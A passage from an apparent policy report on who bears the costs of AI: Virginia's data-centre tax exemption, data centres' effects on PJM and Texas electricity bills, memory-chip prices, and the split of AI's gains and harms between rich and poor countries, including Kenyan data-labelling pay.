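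A data centre can be a good deal for its county but a bad one for the state. The $1.9 billion comes to about $215 for each Virginian, including people who live hundreds of kilometres from any data centre, while the property tax goes to the counties that have them.

Data centre operators in Virginia reported 1,610 net new jobs for 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The state's sales and use tax exemption for data centres cost about $1.2 million per net new job. Bahar and Wright cite $25,000 to $50,000 per job as the usual range for state incentives.

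The $1.2 million figure somewhat overstates the gap, because it compares one year's tax with jobs that may last decades and probably leaves out construction workers. If each job lasted 20 years and needed no further tax breaks, the cost would be $59,000 per year of work. But companies replace their servers several times in 20 years, and the exemption also covers the replacements.

### The case for exemptions

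Supporters point out that the exemption was meant to bring more than jobs. Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reports that the legislature's auditors found few long-term jobs but a "sizable capital investment". Operators reported $48.6 billion of investment in the 2025 budget year, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and local governments can tax much of it every year.

Economists generally want sales tax to fall on what households buy and not on business equipment, because companies pass the tax on in their prices and customers may then pay tax on it again. That is as good a reason to exempt a bakery's ovens as a data centre's servers, but an exemption that starts at $150 million of investment helps only very large firms. AIER's *Plan of Record*, a draft from a free-market research institute, takes this position and recommends welcoming data centres, taxing their capital like anyone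 else's and ending the special deals.

Companies also planned their investments around Virginia's promise to keep the exemption until 2035, with extensions to 2040 and 2050 for operators that invest and hire enough. *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse* (Khalil, 2026) describes the dispute over whether ending the exemption early would damage that reputation. The objection to ending it early is reasonable for existing data centres, but it does not justify offering the same terms to new ones.

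### Do exemptions change where companies build?

The value of an exemption depends mostly on how many data centres would have come without it. If p is the share that came because of the exemption, the state loses tax only on the others, since it would have collected nothing from data centres that went elsewhere. The real cost is then

cost per job attracted = exemption per job × (1 − p) ÷ p

AIER's draft relies on estimates by the economist Timothy Bartik, who concluded in 2018 that between 2% and 25% of the location choices rewarded with typical incentives would have been different without them. At 12%, near the middle of that range, Virginia lost about $8.7 million in sales tax for each job it attracted. At 25%, it lost $3.5 million per job. If 90% of the data centres would have gone elsewhere without the incentive, the loss would be only about $130,000 per job.

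Bartik's range covers incentives of all kinds, and data centres may respond to them more strongly than most businesses do. Equipment is a large part of a data centre's cost, and at least 35 states offer data centres tax incentives, so a state that stops may lose projects to its neighbours. States could all save money if they stopped together, but each has a reason to keep its own incentives.

Bahar and Wright argue that tax breaks matter little for hyperscale sites, because incentives equal only about 2% of construction spending there, compared with 62% for colocation sites. Neither percentage is reliable, because the researchers divided each state's total subsidy among its host counties instead of using what each site received. An exemption from a sales tax of about 6% could equal 62% of construction spending only if the equipment cost ten times as much as the building. In Virginia, the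 exemption was worth about 4% of all investment in 2025, or 12% of investment excluding exempt equipment and software.

Even correct percentages wouldn't show what companies would have done without the money. In the magazine version, Bahar and Wright describe hyperscale sites as "largely investments that would have happened anyway", but in the May paper they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this is true. Power and land probably determine which regions a company considers, but a tax break worth 4% of the investment could still determine which of two similar sites on either side of a state line it chooses.

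Virginia's Senate tried to make the exemption end in January 2027, and the industry warned that investment could stop. The compromise budget of June 2026 kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity. *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the tax will bring in at most $600 million a year. That is less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025. Revenue from the tax will stop growing once data centres use about 55 TWh a year, while the cost of the exemption can keep rising.

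## Whose electricity bills and other prices rise because of AI?

Data centres have pushed up electricity bills on the PJM grid, which covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. In the rest of the United States, their effect on household bills was small up to 2024, and in some places they may have made power cheaper. Where bills rise, people pay more whether or not they use AI, and much of the extra money goes to the owners of existing power plants. AI has also made some computers and phones more expensive by increasing demand for memory chips, which those devices need too.

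### How a data centre gets into a household's bill

A household's electricity bill covers the electricity, the plants that generate it and the lines that deliver it. In wholesale markets, grid operators call on the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them. Suppose existing customers use 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour, and the last plant needed charges $40 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre uses another 50 megawatt-hours, the operator needs a plant that charges $46. Existing customers then pay $6,000 more for that hour, even though the data centre pays the full price for its own electricity.

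Some grids also pay plants to be available on the hottest and coldest days, whether or not they run. The operator forecasts the highest demand in a future year and holds an auction to buy enough capacity to meet it. Because the auction relies on a forecast, a data centre can raise the price before it is finished.

Utilities with local monopolies own the power lines and substations, and in many states the power plants too. State regulators let these companies recover their costs plus a return for shareholders, and decide how much to collect from households, small firms and large customers. A utility may also sign a special contract with a data centre. If the price is below the cost of serving the site, the utility has a reason to recover the difference from its other customers. Two Harvard researchers suspect that this is happening, based partly on an earlier case involving the utility Duke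 (Harvard Magazine, *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill*, 2025).

The last risk is that a data centre never opens, or uses much less power than its owner planned. Kury (2026) warns in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay* that other customers can then be left paying for what the utility built to serve it.

Where a grid has spare capacity, a data centre can also lower bills by sharing the fixed costs. The average rate is

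average rate = (fixed costs + energy price × sales) ÷ sales

The table applies this to an invented utility. A data centre operator wants to buy 2 million megawatt-hours a year from it. Fixed costs include payments for capacity.

| | Before | Data centre joins, spare capacity | Data centre joins, no spare capacity | Utility builds, data centre cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $900 million | $960 million | $1,200 million | $1,200 million |
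| Energy price per megawatt-hour | $30 | $30 | $36 | $30 |
| Sales, megawatt-hours | 10 million | 12 million | 12 million | 10 million |
| Average rate per kilowatt-hour | 12 cents | 11 cents | 13.6 cents | 15 cents |
| Yearly bill for 10,000 kilowatt-hours | $1,200 | $1,100 | $1,360 | $1,500 |

The household saves $100 a year if there is spare capacity and pays $160 more if there isn't. If the data centre cancels after the utility has built everything, the household pays $300 more.

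These figures assume that everyone pays the same rate, but large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour, partly because they are cheaper to serve. Existing customers' bills fall whenever the data centre pays more than it adds to the utility's costs. If the utility has spare capacity, the data centre adds $120 million, or 6 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses, so a special rate of 9 cents would still save the household money, but only $60. Without spare capacity, the data centre adds $432 million, or 21.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the 9-cent rate would raise the household's bill by about $250.

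The busiest few hours of the year determine how many power plants and lines a grid needs. A data centre that cut its use in those hours could connect to a grid that has no room for an ordinary one. EPRI (2026) is testing this in demonstrations with data centres, but the demonstrations don't yet show how many operators would agree to leave expensive chips idle.

### Household prices up to 2024

The best-known evidence that data centres lower bills is *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, written mostly by EPRI researchers. Companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centres seem to lower prices even if they had no effect. Like Alvarez and colleagues, the researchers therefore use old geography to predict where data centres go, in this case the length of interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow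 the highways, and data centres are built near the cables.

The study's coefficient implies that doubling a state's capacity lowers household electricity prices by about 2.4%, not the reported 3.5%. The range is about 1% to 8%, and the drop is about 1.2% using only data from 2019 to 2024. The effect almost disappears when the analysis leaves out the highway data and compares each state with its own past. The larger estimates also share a weakness with the county study, because states with long highways may differ from their neighbours in other ways that affect electricity costs, even after accounting for population and economic output. The study is good evidence against large statewide price increases before 2025, but weaker evidence of a decrease.

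Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, compare utilities instead of states and find the opposite. When a data centre arrived between 2010 and 2024, household rates rose by 2.1% and the average rate for all customers by 2.7%. At utilities that belong to private investors, the average rise was 5.6%. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) adds that the effect was smaller at publicly owned utilities and absent at cooperatives, which belong to their customers. (The 2.1% describes what happens after a data centre arrives, so it isn't an increase in the national average, as the headline suggests.)

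Investor-owned utilities earn a return on what they build, which fits this pattern. Meeks and colleagues find that investment and the asset value on which regulators allow a return both rose. Prices rose less where the utility made better use of its existing equipment, as in the invented example. They rose more in states that have opened generation to competition, where higher wholesale prices reach customers more directly.

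For a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, close to the American average, 2.1% is about $38 a year at the July 2026 average price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour. The county estimates in the previous section differ just as much in direction. Together, these studies suggest that most households gained or lost tens of dollars a year before 2025.

*Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025), which summarises Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's work, says that growing demand from data centres could raise or lower retail prices. Both sides of the debate quote the laboratory's price figures. States where demand grew tended to have smaller price increases, but this is a correlation, and cheap power may have attracted the demand. The main exception to this pattern was PJM, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026),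 a report by the consultancy E3 that an association of data centre companies paid for.

### The jump in PJM's capacity prices

PJM's auctions set a price per megawatt of capacity per day. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices below. The last column shows what a household that draws 3 kilowatts in the grid's busiest hour would pay at each price if its supplier passed on the full cost.

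| Year of supply, from June | Price per megawatt per day | Household's cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $356 |

The price in the first row was unusually low, so the rise looks somewhat larger than it would from an earlier starting point. Some customers are also partly protected. A utility that owns power plants both pays and receives the high price for capacity, and regulators can make it pass the income on to customers.

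Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates data centres' share of auction costs by calculating what the auctions would have cost without them. It attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, according to BTW Media, and $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion (46%) over the last four auctions. For the household in the table, the data centres' share would average a little under $160 a year, since part of the $29.4 billion pays for capacity that the data centres use themselves.

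PJM's customers haven't yet paid most of the sum, because the auctions cover supply until May 2029. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) describes it as a cost to customers over roughly the past two years, but that is about when the auctions took place.

A fairly small increase in demand can sharply raise the price everyone pays for electricity capacity, because supply hardly responds in the short run. If a grid buys 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, the bill is $3.65 billion a year. Suppose data centres add 5,000 megawatts and the price doubles. They pay $365 million a year for their own capacity, but everyone else's capacity bill doubles to $7.3 billion. Data centre companies can truthfully say that they pay the same price as everyone else, even though other customers pay an extra $3.65 billion, ten times what the data centres pay.

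The estimate may be too high. It includes forecast data centres, some of which companies will never build, and it covers all data centres, not only those that run AI. It also assumes that the same power plants would have been on offer without data centres, although weaker demand might have led some owners to close plants. The estimate could also be too low, because a cap limited auction prices. The monitor calculated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions, Utility Dive (2026) reports. But few people now dispute that data centres caused a good part of the increase. Even E3, whose report argues that there is no evidence that other customers subsidised data centres in the past, attributes part of the first price jump to growing demand, mainly from data centres.

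### Who receives the money

A 1,000-megawatt power plant would have earned about $10.6 million from PJM's capacity payments in 2024/25. At the latest price, it would earn $119 million a year for the same service. Customers pay for this increase through higher prices.

Defenders of the auctions reply that high prices are supposed to attract new plants, which would later bring prices down. But New Jersey's report says investors are holding back because they can't tell how many data centres will come or how PJM will change its rules. Gas turbines are also on back order for years. Meanwhile, customers are paying much more for little additional capacity.

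Data centres have also raised wholesale energy prices. *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), estimates that by 2025 the increase was 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia. It simulates which generating units run each hour in 23 regional markets, with limits on how much power can flow between them. In its preferred scenario for 2028, the national increase is 12.3%. Roughly half of the extra money generators receive is a transfer to plants whose costs are below the market price. The rest presumably covers the cost of producing more electricity from more expensive plants.

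If wholesale energy makes up 40% of a household's bill, a 6.9% rise in the wholesale price adds just under 3% to the bill. That is consistent with retail rates rising slightly, or even falling where the data centre helps pay for the power lines.

### Texas, and the cost of new lines

Texas has no capacity auction like PJM's, so data centres affect bills there mainly through wholesale electricity prices and transmission charges. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, model what would happen if companies completed all 371 data centre projects announced in the state, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $164 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. About $112 of this comes from higher wholesale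 prices and $52 from transmission charges.

Building new gas plants near the data centres would reduce the increase to $92, but people downwind would breathe the exhaust. If data centres paid none of the cost of transmission, the increase would be $187, so charging them for new lines helps but leaves most of the increase in place. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because developers often announce more projects than they build.

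In a Cornell study, Feng and You examined power lines and other infrastructure on four large American grids between 2020 and 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), they estimate that data centre growth added $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs in 2025, of which data centres paid 38%. Residents bore most of the other $5.13 billion. That $5.13 billion would be about $40 per household if all American households shared it equally, but it is concentrated on those four grids. Feng and You also find that data centres raised wholesale prices by nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth and almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. These local effects are larger than Kay and colleagues' national average, as one would expect where lines into a region are full and cheaper power can't get in.

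Another estimate of the cost of local grid congestion is much smaller. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* cites a University of Southern California study that found an area's first data centre added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the congestion part of the wholesale price in the following year. If a supplier passed on the full increase, a household would pay $23 more a year.

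### Why people disagree about the cause

As data centres grew, nearly everything else that goes into an electricity bill was getting more expensive. US household electricity rates rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, according to Utility Dive's report on Berkeley Lab's July 2026 update, while electricity sales grew by only about 6%, based on figures from the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. Most of the 33% was general inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the average price for all customers was just 3% higher than in 2019, and it rose by 2.6% in 2025 alone. The timing of the 2025 rise fits the jump in PJM's capacity prices, which reached customers from June 2025, but a national average can't show what caused it.

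Fuel and weather are rival explanations for higher electricity prices. Rhodium Group points out that liquefied gas exports and armed conflicts have made cheap domestic gas less certain, and that wind and solar power have stopped getting cheaper. Average prices in California rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, mainly because of wildfire costs, though the state added few data centres relative to its size. Virginia added the most data centres, but its household prices rose by about as much as the average. Utilities everywhere have also been replacing old power lines and strengthening lines against storms.

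Sometimes a single project does several of these things. For example, a utility might need to spend $70 million replacing an ageing line, but instead spend $100 million on a larger one because a data centre is coming. The data centre would pay $30 million if it were charged only for the extra cost, or $50 million if it were charged by use and used half of the line. Both rules are defensible, and the choice between them shifts $20 million between the data centre and other customers. Cornell's 38% depends on rules of this kind.

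Secrecy makes it harder to check whose bills rise because of data centres. NPR cites a University of Mary Washington study that found non-disclosure agreements in 80% of the Virginia localities with existing, approved or proposed data centres. Contracts between utilities and data centres are often confidential too, so outsiders can't see what a data centre pays for a new substation.

Comparing neighbourhoods reveals little about how much data centres raise electricity bills. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared household bills in ZIP codes with data centres and in ZIP codes without them that had similar bills beforehand. The difference was about $0.90 a month and could have been due to chance. But PJM's capacity price affects customers across the whole state, so both groups would have paid it, and the comparison can't show its effect.

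### The same increase at different incomes

Higher electricity bills are regressive. An extra $120 a year is 0.6% of a $20,000 income and 0.06% of a $200,000 one. The gap remains wide even if the richer household uses twice as much power. If the price rises by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, the poorer household pays $80 more for 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.4% of its income, and the richer one pays $160 more for 16,000, or 0.08%. Regulators can make the increase more regressive by collecting it through the fixed monthly charge, which is the same however much power a household uses.

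Higher electricity rates take a larger share of many poor households' budgets because these households already spend more of their budget on energy. A quarter of low-income households spend more than 15% of their budget on energy, compared with about 3% for an average household, according to research cited in the Roosevelt Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Alley Is a Cautionary Tale for Equity and Climate*. If two-thirds of that spending is on electricity, a 10% rise in rates takes 1% of the budget of a household that spends 15% on energy, and 0.2% of the average household's.

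People who can't pay their electricity bills may lose power. Yañez-Barnuevo reports in *Data Center Resources* that American utilities disconnected customers 3.5 million times in 2024 and perhaps 4 million times in 2025. Brookings' *Confronting and addressing rising energy bills linked to data centers* describes households going into debt to avoid disconnection, or living at dangerous temperatures after it. No one has shown how many of these disconnections data centres caused, and rents, food prices and hot summers also affect who falls behind. But a small increase in bills can harm a household already close to disconnection much more than the dollar amount suggests.

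Renters have fewer ways than homeowners to cut their bills. A homeowner can insulate the attic or install solar panels, while a tenant usually has to keep the heating and windows the landlord chose. Where rent includes electricity, the landlord pays first and will probably try to recover the money by raising the rent when the lease is renewed.

Feng and You find that lower-income and rural households bear the heaviest burden, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). The finding on rural households is less certain than the one on income, because cooperatives serve much of rural America, and Meeks and colleagues found no increase in the cooperatives' rates up to 2024.

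### Small firms and people across the state line

Businesses pay for capacity too. Utility Dive quotes an estimate that the monthly capacity charge for an industrial customer with 10 megawatts of demand will rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. At the same rates, a restaurant with 50 kilowatts of demand would go from paying $30 a month to $350, an increase of almost $4,000 a year. If every restaurant nearby faces the same increase, it can pass the cost on to its customers by raising prices. A small manufacturer that competes with firms in Georgia or Mexico probably has to accept a lower profit or sell less.

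Since 2019, rates have nevertheless risen more for households (33%) than for commercial (26%) or industrial (27%) customers. Regulators may have protected businesses at households' expense. It is equally possible that local lines, which make up a larger share of a household's bill than of a factory's, have become more expensive to build and repair.

Customers in neighbouring states pay without getting the property tax that a data centre brings to its county. Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative says the costs of PJM's capacity auctions are "spread across the region to every business and resident that has an electricity meter." NPR cites an estimate that Maryland customers pay an extra $168 to $216 a year, mainly because of data centres. Kay and colleagues find that higher energy prices also spread across the region. When northern Virginia needs more power, plants elsewhere sell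 it there, and prices rise in places that have few data centres of their own. Maryland residents would therefore still pay for Virginia's data centres even if their own state banned them.

### Phones, computers and the memory they share with AI

AI affects the price of electronics mainly through DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. AI chips use a stacked form called high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte, so each gigabyte a factory switches to making for AI means about three fewer for phones and laptops. New factories take years to build, so manufacturers can't quickly replace the lost supply.

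In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. The same month, Raspberry Pi, a British company that makes small, cheap computers, raised the price of its model with the most memory from $120 to $145, and blamed competition for memory from AI data centres. In February 2026 it raised the price again, to $205. This is an extreme case, because memory accounts for so much of the cost of making that computer.

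The effect on an ordinary phone is smaller, and probably regressive. Suppose a $200 phone contains $30 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60. If memory doubles in price and the makers pass on the whole increase, the price of the cheap phone rises by 15% and that of the expensive one by 6%. A maker can also keep the price the same and put in less memory, which leaves buyers with a slower phone that they have to replace sooner. Price statistics can easily miss this loss of quality.

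Most of the extra money buyers pay goes to memory makers and their shareholders. AI isn't the only reason they can charge so much. A glut in 2023 caused heavy losses, and the industry cut investment, so prices started low and supply grew slowly when demand returned. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage of AI memory to last until at least the end of 2027, which would keep phone makers competing for factory space for at least another year. An extra $30 for a phone every three years is small compared with the electricity bill for an American on PJM's grid, but for someone in Lagos who buys a $200 phone, it may be the most noticeable price increase AI has caused.

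## How do the gains and costs divide between countries?

The profits from AI go mainly to the owners of companies in the United States and the few other countries that make leading models and chips. Some poorer countries sell minerals and cheap labour to the industry. Most countries buy their AI from abroad, and how much they gain depends heavily on the price, which has been falling. AI's climate damage reaches every country, including those that hardly use it.

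When someone in Nairobi pays $20 for a month's chatbot subscription, most of the money leaves Kenya at once. Kenya keeps little beyond any sales tax and what the user pays for internet access. A handful of wealthy countries have most of the computing power needed to train and run AI, according to a study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues cited by aigovernanceforall, so other countries have to rent it.

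### Minerals and data work from the same countries

In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) examines the pressure that AI puts on natural resources and workers in the places that supply them. She borrows the term "footprint" from ecological accounting but uses it to describe this pressure rather than measure it, because official statistics don't separate AI or data work from other industries. Her two case studies draw on published research, trade figures, government records and her own years of fieldwork.

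Argentina supplies the United States with data work and with lithium for batteries. It has about a fifth of the world's lithium resources, but economic instability has discouraged the investment needed to process the metal there. Mining caused 28 social conflicts in the country in 2022. Many of the data workers are male graduates in their twenties and thirties who have a main job and label data through online platforms to earn dollars. Their main employers provide the social insurance that the platforms don't. Some of the dollars pass through informal currency markets, where the government may collect no tax.

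Madagascar is a poor country where a joint venture between a Japanese and a South Korean company mines nickel and cobalt, and French start-ups hire small local firms for data work. In 2021 mining produced 4.8% of Madagascar's GDP and almost a third of its exports, but only 1.07% of government revenue, so it contributed less than a quarter as much revenue per dollar of output as the economy as a whole. Three-quarters of the data workers have degrees, yet many of the younger ones live with their parents because they can't afford to live alone. Tubaro argues that their families are in effect subsidising the AI industry. Promotion is difficult because French clients manage the work themselves or give the supervisory jobs to contractors in North Africa.

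Tubaro concludes that the trades in minerals and data work follow older patterns of inequality, in which rich countries obtain materials and labour cheaply and keep the more profitable stages of production. Madagascar fits this well, since France once ruled it and the two still share a language and similar laws. In Argentina, the recent economic crisis seems to matter more than these older patterns. Tubaro chose countries that export both, so her cases can't show how common the combination is.

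AI is less closely linked to mining than to data work such as labelling, which exists because AI companies need it. Car and phone makers would need lithium and cobalt even without AI. Tubaro cites an estimate by Berthelot and colleagues that running one generative AI service for a year takes as much metal and mineral as making 5,659 smartphones. Nearly all of that is in web servers and users' own devices, many of which people would have bought anyway.

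### What data workers earn

Some of the best evidence on data workers' pay comes from Kenya. CBS News reported that workers there earned $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax, and that OpenAI had agreed to pay the contractor Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker. By those figures, workers received 12% to 16% of what OpenAI agreed to pay. The rest had to cover managers, offices and computers, some of them in Kenya, as well as any profit for Sama, which is based in California.

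Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, gave Sama 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023. Sama's lowest salary in Kenya is now about $238 a month. This is above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama's own calculation leaves out food for a worker's dependants. Sama offers no permanent contracts, even to people who have worked there for years. The score is a rough guide because Fairwork awards a point only when it can confirm good practice, and Sama did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff. They instead interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other contacts and social media, a method that may have attracted people with complaints.

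WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers. Men averaged about $200 a month from their main employer or platform and women about $170. Most earned at least the minimum wage for comparable jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover living costs plus the expenses of working for themselves, such as internet and power. The respondents were volunteers, and they answered during a wave of layoffs in which more than 1,000 people lost their jobs after Meta ended a contract with Sama. Scale AI, an American data-labelling company, told AFP (2025) that its hourly rates match or exceed local minimum wages. That may well be true, but the Kenyan survey shows that workers can earn the minimum wage and still be unable to cover their living and work expenses.

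Content moderators in Kenya have complaints besides low pay. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), workers describe waiting "on the bench" for months without pay while remaining on call. Software scores their speed and accuracy, and the scores affect their bonuses and contracts. A moderator from Tigray, in Ethiopia, had to make quick decisions about violent posts from the war there, and lost bonuses when his decisions differed from the software's. These individual accounts don't show how common such experiences are.

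Rising demand for data work hasn't necessarily raised pay, because clients can send the work to any country with educated people and an internet connection. An early Kenyan worker on the platform Remotasks told WageIndicator that he earned $10 to $20 an hour in 2020, then less and less as others joined. Chinese AI companies now hire Kenyans too, through informal subcontractors who are harder to hold responsible, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*.

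### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

Defenders of data work reply that Kenyans should compare it with the other jobs they could get, not with jobs in California. A randomised trial, *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021), supports them. It followed 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's free training course. By lottery, some got the course, some got the course and a referral for a job at Sama, and the rest got neither.

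After two and a half years, people in the referral group earned 37% more than those who got neither training nor a referral, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower, at about 20%. Women gained more than men. Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably around twice as large. Much of the increase in earnings came from more work, with hours up by about a fifth and earnings per hour up by roughly 13%. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that the group also had more savings and was more satisfied with life. Training without a referral raised neither employment nor earnings.

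The trial began in 2017, when Sama's average pay was about 2.5 times the minimum wage, and the jobs involved tasks such as tagging images. The trial can't show whether moderating violent material, or waiting for tasks on a platform, is also better than the alternatives. But it is good evidence that a formal data job can help a poor person in Nairobi a great deal, even if she gets a small share of what the client pays.

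The workers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch wanted the jobs to continue, but with better treatment. Higher pay need not cost clients much. If Sama had doubled a $2 hourly wage and passed on the whole increase, OpenAI would have paid $14.50 an hour instead of $12.50, or 16% more. But a client can avoid even a small increase by moving the work to another country.

### What a country gains from imported AI

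A country that buys AI can become more productive without becoming better off. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) analyse this in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, using a model of a country that imports all its AI.

Suppose firms in such a country employ 100,000 clerks at $10,000 a year each, and AI becomes able to do all their work. The clerks find other jobs in which they produce as much as before. The AI company could charge a price close to its own costs, say $200 million a year, or it could raise the price until AI is only slightly cheaper for firms than the clerks.

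| | No AI | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the office work | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Former clerks' output in new jobs | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fees paid abroad | 0 | −200 | −1,000 |
| Income left in the country | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

At the monopoly price, the country produces twice as much but keeps none of the gain. If the AI company were local, its profits would be income for someone in the country. Because the company is foreign, the high fee is a loss to the country, although it is a transfer for the world as a whole.

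The fee can't go any higher in this example, because firms would go back to employing clerks. In the simplest version of Athey and Scott Morton's model, where the country trades everything at fixed world prices, cheaper AI always raises national income, although some workers lose. Their main model is less reassuring. In it, customers value having many firms to choose from, and the AI company charges each firm a fixed access fee as well as a fee for use. The effect on people's welfare is then

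welfare with AI ÷ welfare before = (c₀ ÷ c₁)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (Y₁ ÷ Y₀)^(1 + α ÷ (σ − 1))

Here c₀ and c₁ are the cost of making one unit before and after AI, and Y₀ and Y₁ are national income before and after. The share of spending that goes to industries using AI is α, and σ measures how easily customers switch between firms. F is a licence fee that each firm pays at home, which goes back to households, and φ is the access fee that goes abroad. The first term covers cheaper production, the second covers firms driven out by the access fee, and the third covers changes in income.

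Suppose α is 0.5 and σ is 2, AI halves the labour needed for each unit, and displaced workers find other jobs at the same wage. The AI company earns close to the most it can by charging 30% of the old unit cost for use, plus an access fee equal to a quarter of the licence fee. Production costs fall by 20%, but a quarter of the firms disappear and national income falls by 6%, because some of what firms earned now goes abroad. The terms are about 1.12, 0.89 and 0.91, which multiply to 0.91, so people are 9% worse off. Each firm still buys AI because it would otherwise lose customers to rivals that have it.

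This result depends on how much people value variety. The same numbers give a gain of about 5% if the lost variety is left out. The finding on displaced workers may matter more. A higher price for AI would normally help them, because firms would use less of it and hire more people. But once firms have switched completely to AI, a moderate price rise brings back no jobs and only raises the prices of what the former clerks buy. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm".

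The market for models doesn't currently look like a monopoly. *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that the prices of large models have fallen and that the technology giants face some competition, but that significant risks to competition remain across the industry. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what sellers of other models can charge. Chips are a more likely bottleneck, since a country that runs a free model still has to buy or rent them.

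AI can hurt a country that exports the work it replaces, even if the country's own firms can buy AI cheaply. If American companies stop paying for call centres in Manila, for example, the Philippines loses export income. Athey and Scott Morton leave this effect out of their main model, but they expect it to worsen the problems they describe.

### Who can afford a subscription?

A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, slightly more than a month's pay on Sama's lowest Kenyan salary. By the United Nations' 2% standard, applied earlier to American households, it is affordable only where income per person is at least $12,000 a year. In a country with an average income of $2,000, the limit would be about $3.30 a month. Dozens of countries meet the standard at $20, including all those the World Bank classes as high-income, which starts at roughly $14,000 a person. aigovernanceforall is therefore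 too pessimistic in concluding that only a handful of wealthy countries do. No country meets the standard for the $200 monthly subscription. In Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan and Haiti, a year of it costs more than the average person's entire income.

As in the United States, the test leaves out the free versions of the main chatbots, which answer ordinary questions well. A local company can also run an open-weight model and charge local prices. But a free chatbot still requires a phone and an internet connection, and Tubaro notes that internet access is so expensive in Madagascar that few people can do data work from home.

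Fan and Nguyen found that AI saves a much larger share of GDP in rich countries than in poor ones. Most of this gap must come from people in poor countries using AI much less. Low wages can't explain it, because GDP per person is low in the same places. But the data cover only Claude, and use of free chatbots built into phones and messaging apps may be more even.

### Where doctors and teachers are scarce

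The best argument that poor countries could gain most is that AI can provide help where there is otherwise none. Suppose a visit to a doctor is worth $50 to a patient, and a chatbot's advice is worth 60% as much. Someone with no doctor within reach gains $30 from the chatbot, while someone who lives near a clinic will still see the doctor and may gain only $10 from asking the chatbot first. The same reasoning applies to a pupil whose school has no mathematics teacher.

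Valuing AI by the wages of the people it assists leaves out much of its benefit in low-wage countries. By this measure, an hour of tutoring in Tanzania is worth far less than an hour in Boston, even if both pupils learn the same amount.

AI's mistakes are also more dangerous where doctors are scarce, because patients have nobody to correct bad advice. Even good advice may not help much if the nearest pharmacy has no antibiotics. Poor countries are therefore likely to gain most where AI supports a nurse or an untrained teacher already working there, and least where the medicine, electricity or school building is missing too.

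### Climate damage in every country

Tubaro places AI's carbon footprint mainly in the countries with the data centres. Much of the carbon dioxide is emitted there, but it warms the whole world. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and a quarter of its economic output, so of the $20 billion in climate damage that Muller attributes to American data centres in 2025, about $15 billion would fall on other countries if damage were proportional to output, and about $19 billion if it were proportional to population. Hot countries where many people farm will probably lose a larger share of their income than rich, cool ones.

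$20 billion is about $2.40 per person worldwide. AI's share would be roughly 40 to 70 cents, depending on how much of data centres' electricity one attributes to AI. Even light use of a free chatbot is probably worth more than that to a farmer in Madagascar. But she bears the damage whether or not she has a phone, and each year of emissions adds to it.

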